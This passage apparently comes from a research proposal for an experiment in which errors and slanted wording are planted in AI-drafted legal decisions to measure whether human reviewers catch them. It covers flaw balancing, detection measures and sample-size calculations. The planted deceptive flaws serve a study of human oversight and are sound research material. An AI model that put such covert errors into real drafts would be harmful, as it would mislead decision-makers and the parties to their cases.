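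Making the flaws takes some care. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that an AI model refused to state a falsehood in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the deception. The developers therefore had software insert the errors after the model had finished. Slanted wording is harder to insert that way, but researchers could ask a model to write for one party, as Cho and colleagues did. They could then use the coverage test to confirm that nothing is missing.

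The flaws also have to be equally serious. If the fake case would settle the appeal and the missing fact is trivial, the result will only reflect the researchers' choice of flaws. Independent lawyers should rate beforehand how much each flaw ought to matter to someone who doesn't notice it. Half the flaws should favour the worker and half the employer, so that a general sympathy for workers isn't mistaken for an effect of the drafts.

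Researchers should prevent participants from using their own chatbots, or at least record any use. When the same developers gave an AI model both a draft and its source, it corrected every planted error in all 15 runs.

The experiment's main measures are detection and outcome. Detection is scored with hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′. Outcome is how much more often people rule for the side the flaw favours than they do after a clean draft. This figure includes people who caught the flaw and corrected for it, so it combines two steps of the harm chain, the miss rate and the effect on decisions, without assuming they are independent.

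### How many decisions it would take

Small shifts need a very large experiment. Suppose 50% of people rule for the employer after a clean draft and 53% after one that favours the employer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive (two-sided), each group needs:

> decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350

With four groups, that comes to about 17,400 decisions. Larger shifts need far fewer:

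| Shift from 50% | Decisions per group |
|---|---|
| 3 points | About 4,350 |
| 5 points | About 1,560 |
| 10 points | About 385 |
| 15 points | About 170 |

The Los Angeles trial had 204 case reviews per group, enough to detect a shift of about 14 percentage points. An experiment of that size would probably reveal the effect of a decisive omission but miss the effect of slanted wording, and a careless reader could conclude that slanted wording does no harm. Differences in how often reviewers catch errors are easier to find. About 350 drafts per group is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 30% from one of 40%.

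The true effect of slant could be smaller than 3 points. In the first set of invented numbers, reviewers miss 70% of slanted drafts, and 3% of the missed drafts change the outcome. That is a shift of 2.1 points, and detecting it would take about 8,900 decisions per group.

Researchers could use fewer decisions by comparing drafts slanted towards the worker with drafts slanted towards the employer. If slant works equally well in both directions, a 3-point effect becomes a 6-point difference between the groups, which takes about 1,090 decisions per group to detect. This comparison can't show how far either slant moved decisions from those made with a clean draft, so a smaller group given clean drafts would still be useful.

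Several decisions by one person also provide less information than the same number by different people, because some referees are stricter than others. If each person made 12 decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same person were 0.05, the required sample would grow from 4,350 to about 6,750. Giving everyone a mixture of all four kinds of draft would remove most of this problem, since a strict referee would affect every group equally. But someone who finds a fake case in her third draft may check the remaining nine much more carefully.

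Law students would be good enough for a pilot, but the full experiment needs people who decide cases for a living. Recruiting enough of them would be ambitious but possible, since the 1,559 trial judges in the Pakistani study could supply about 18,700 decisions if each decided 12 short cases.

The experiment can't measure how often each error occurs in real drafts, which requires auditing those drafts with the tests above. It also can't measure how often a wrong outcome stands. To estimate that, researchers could give the flawed decisions to lawyers for the losing side, see which errors they find, and have retired appeals judges rule on the challenges.
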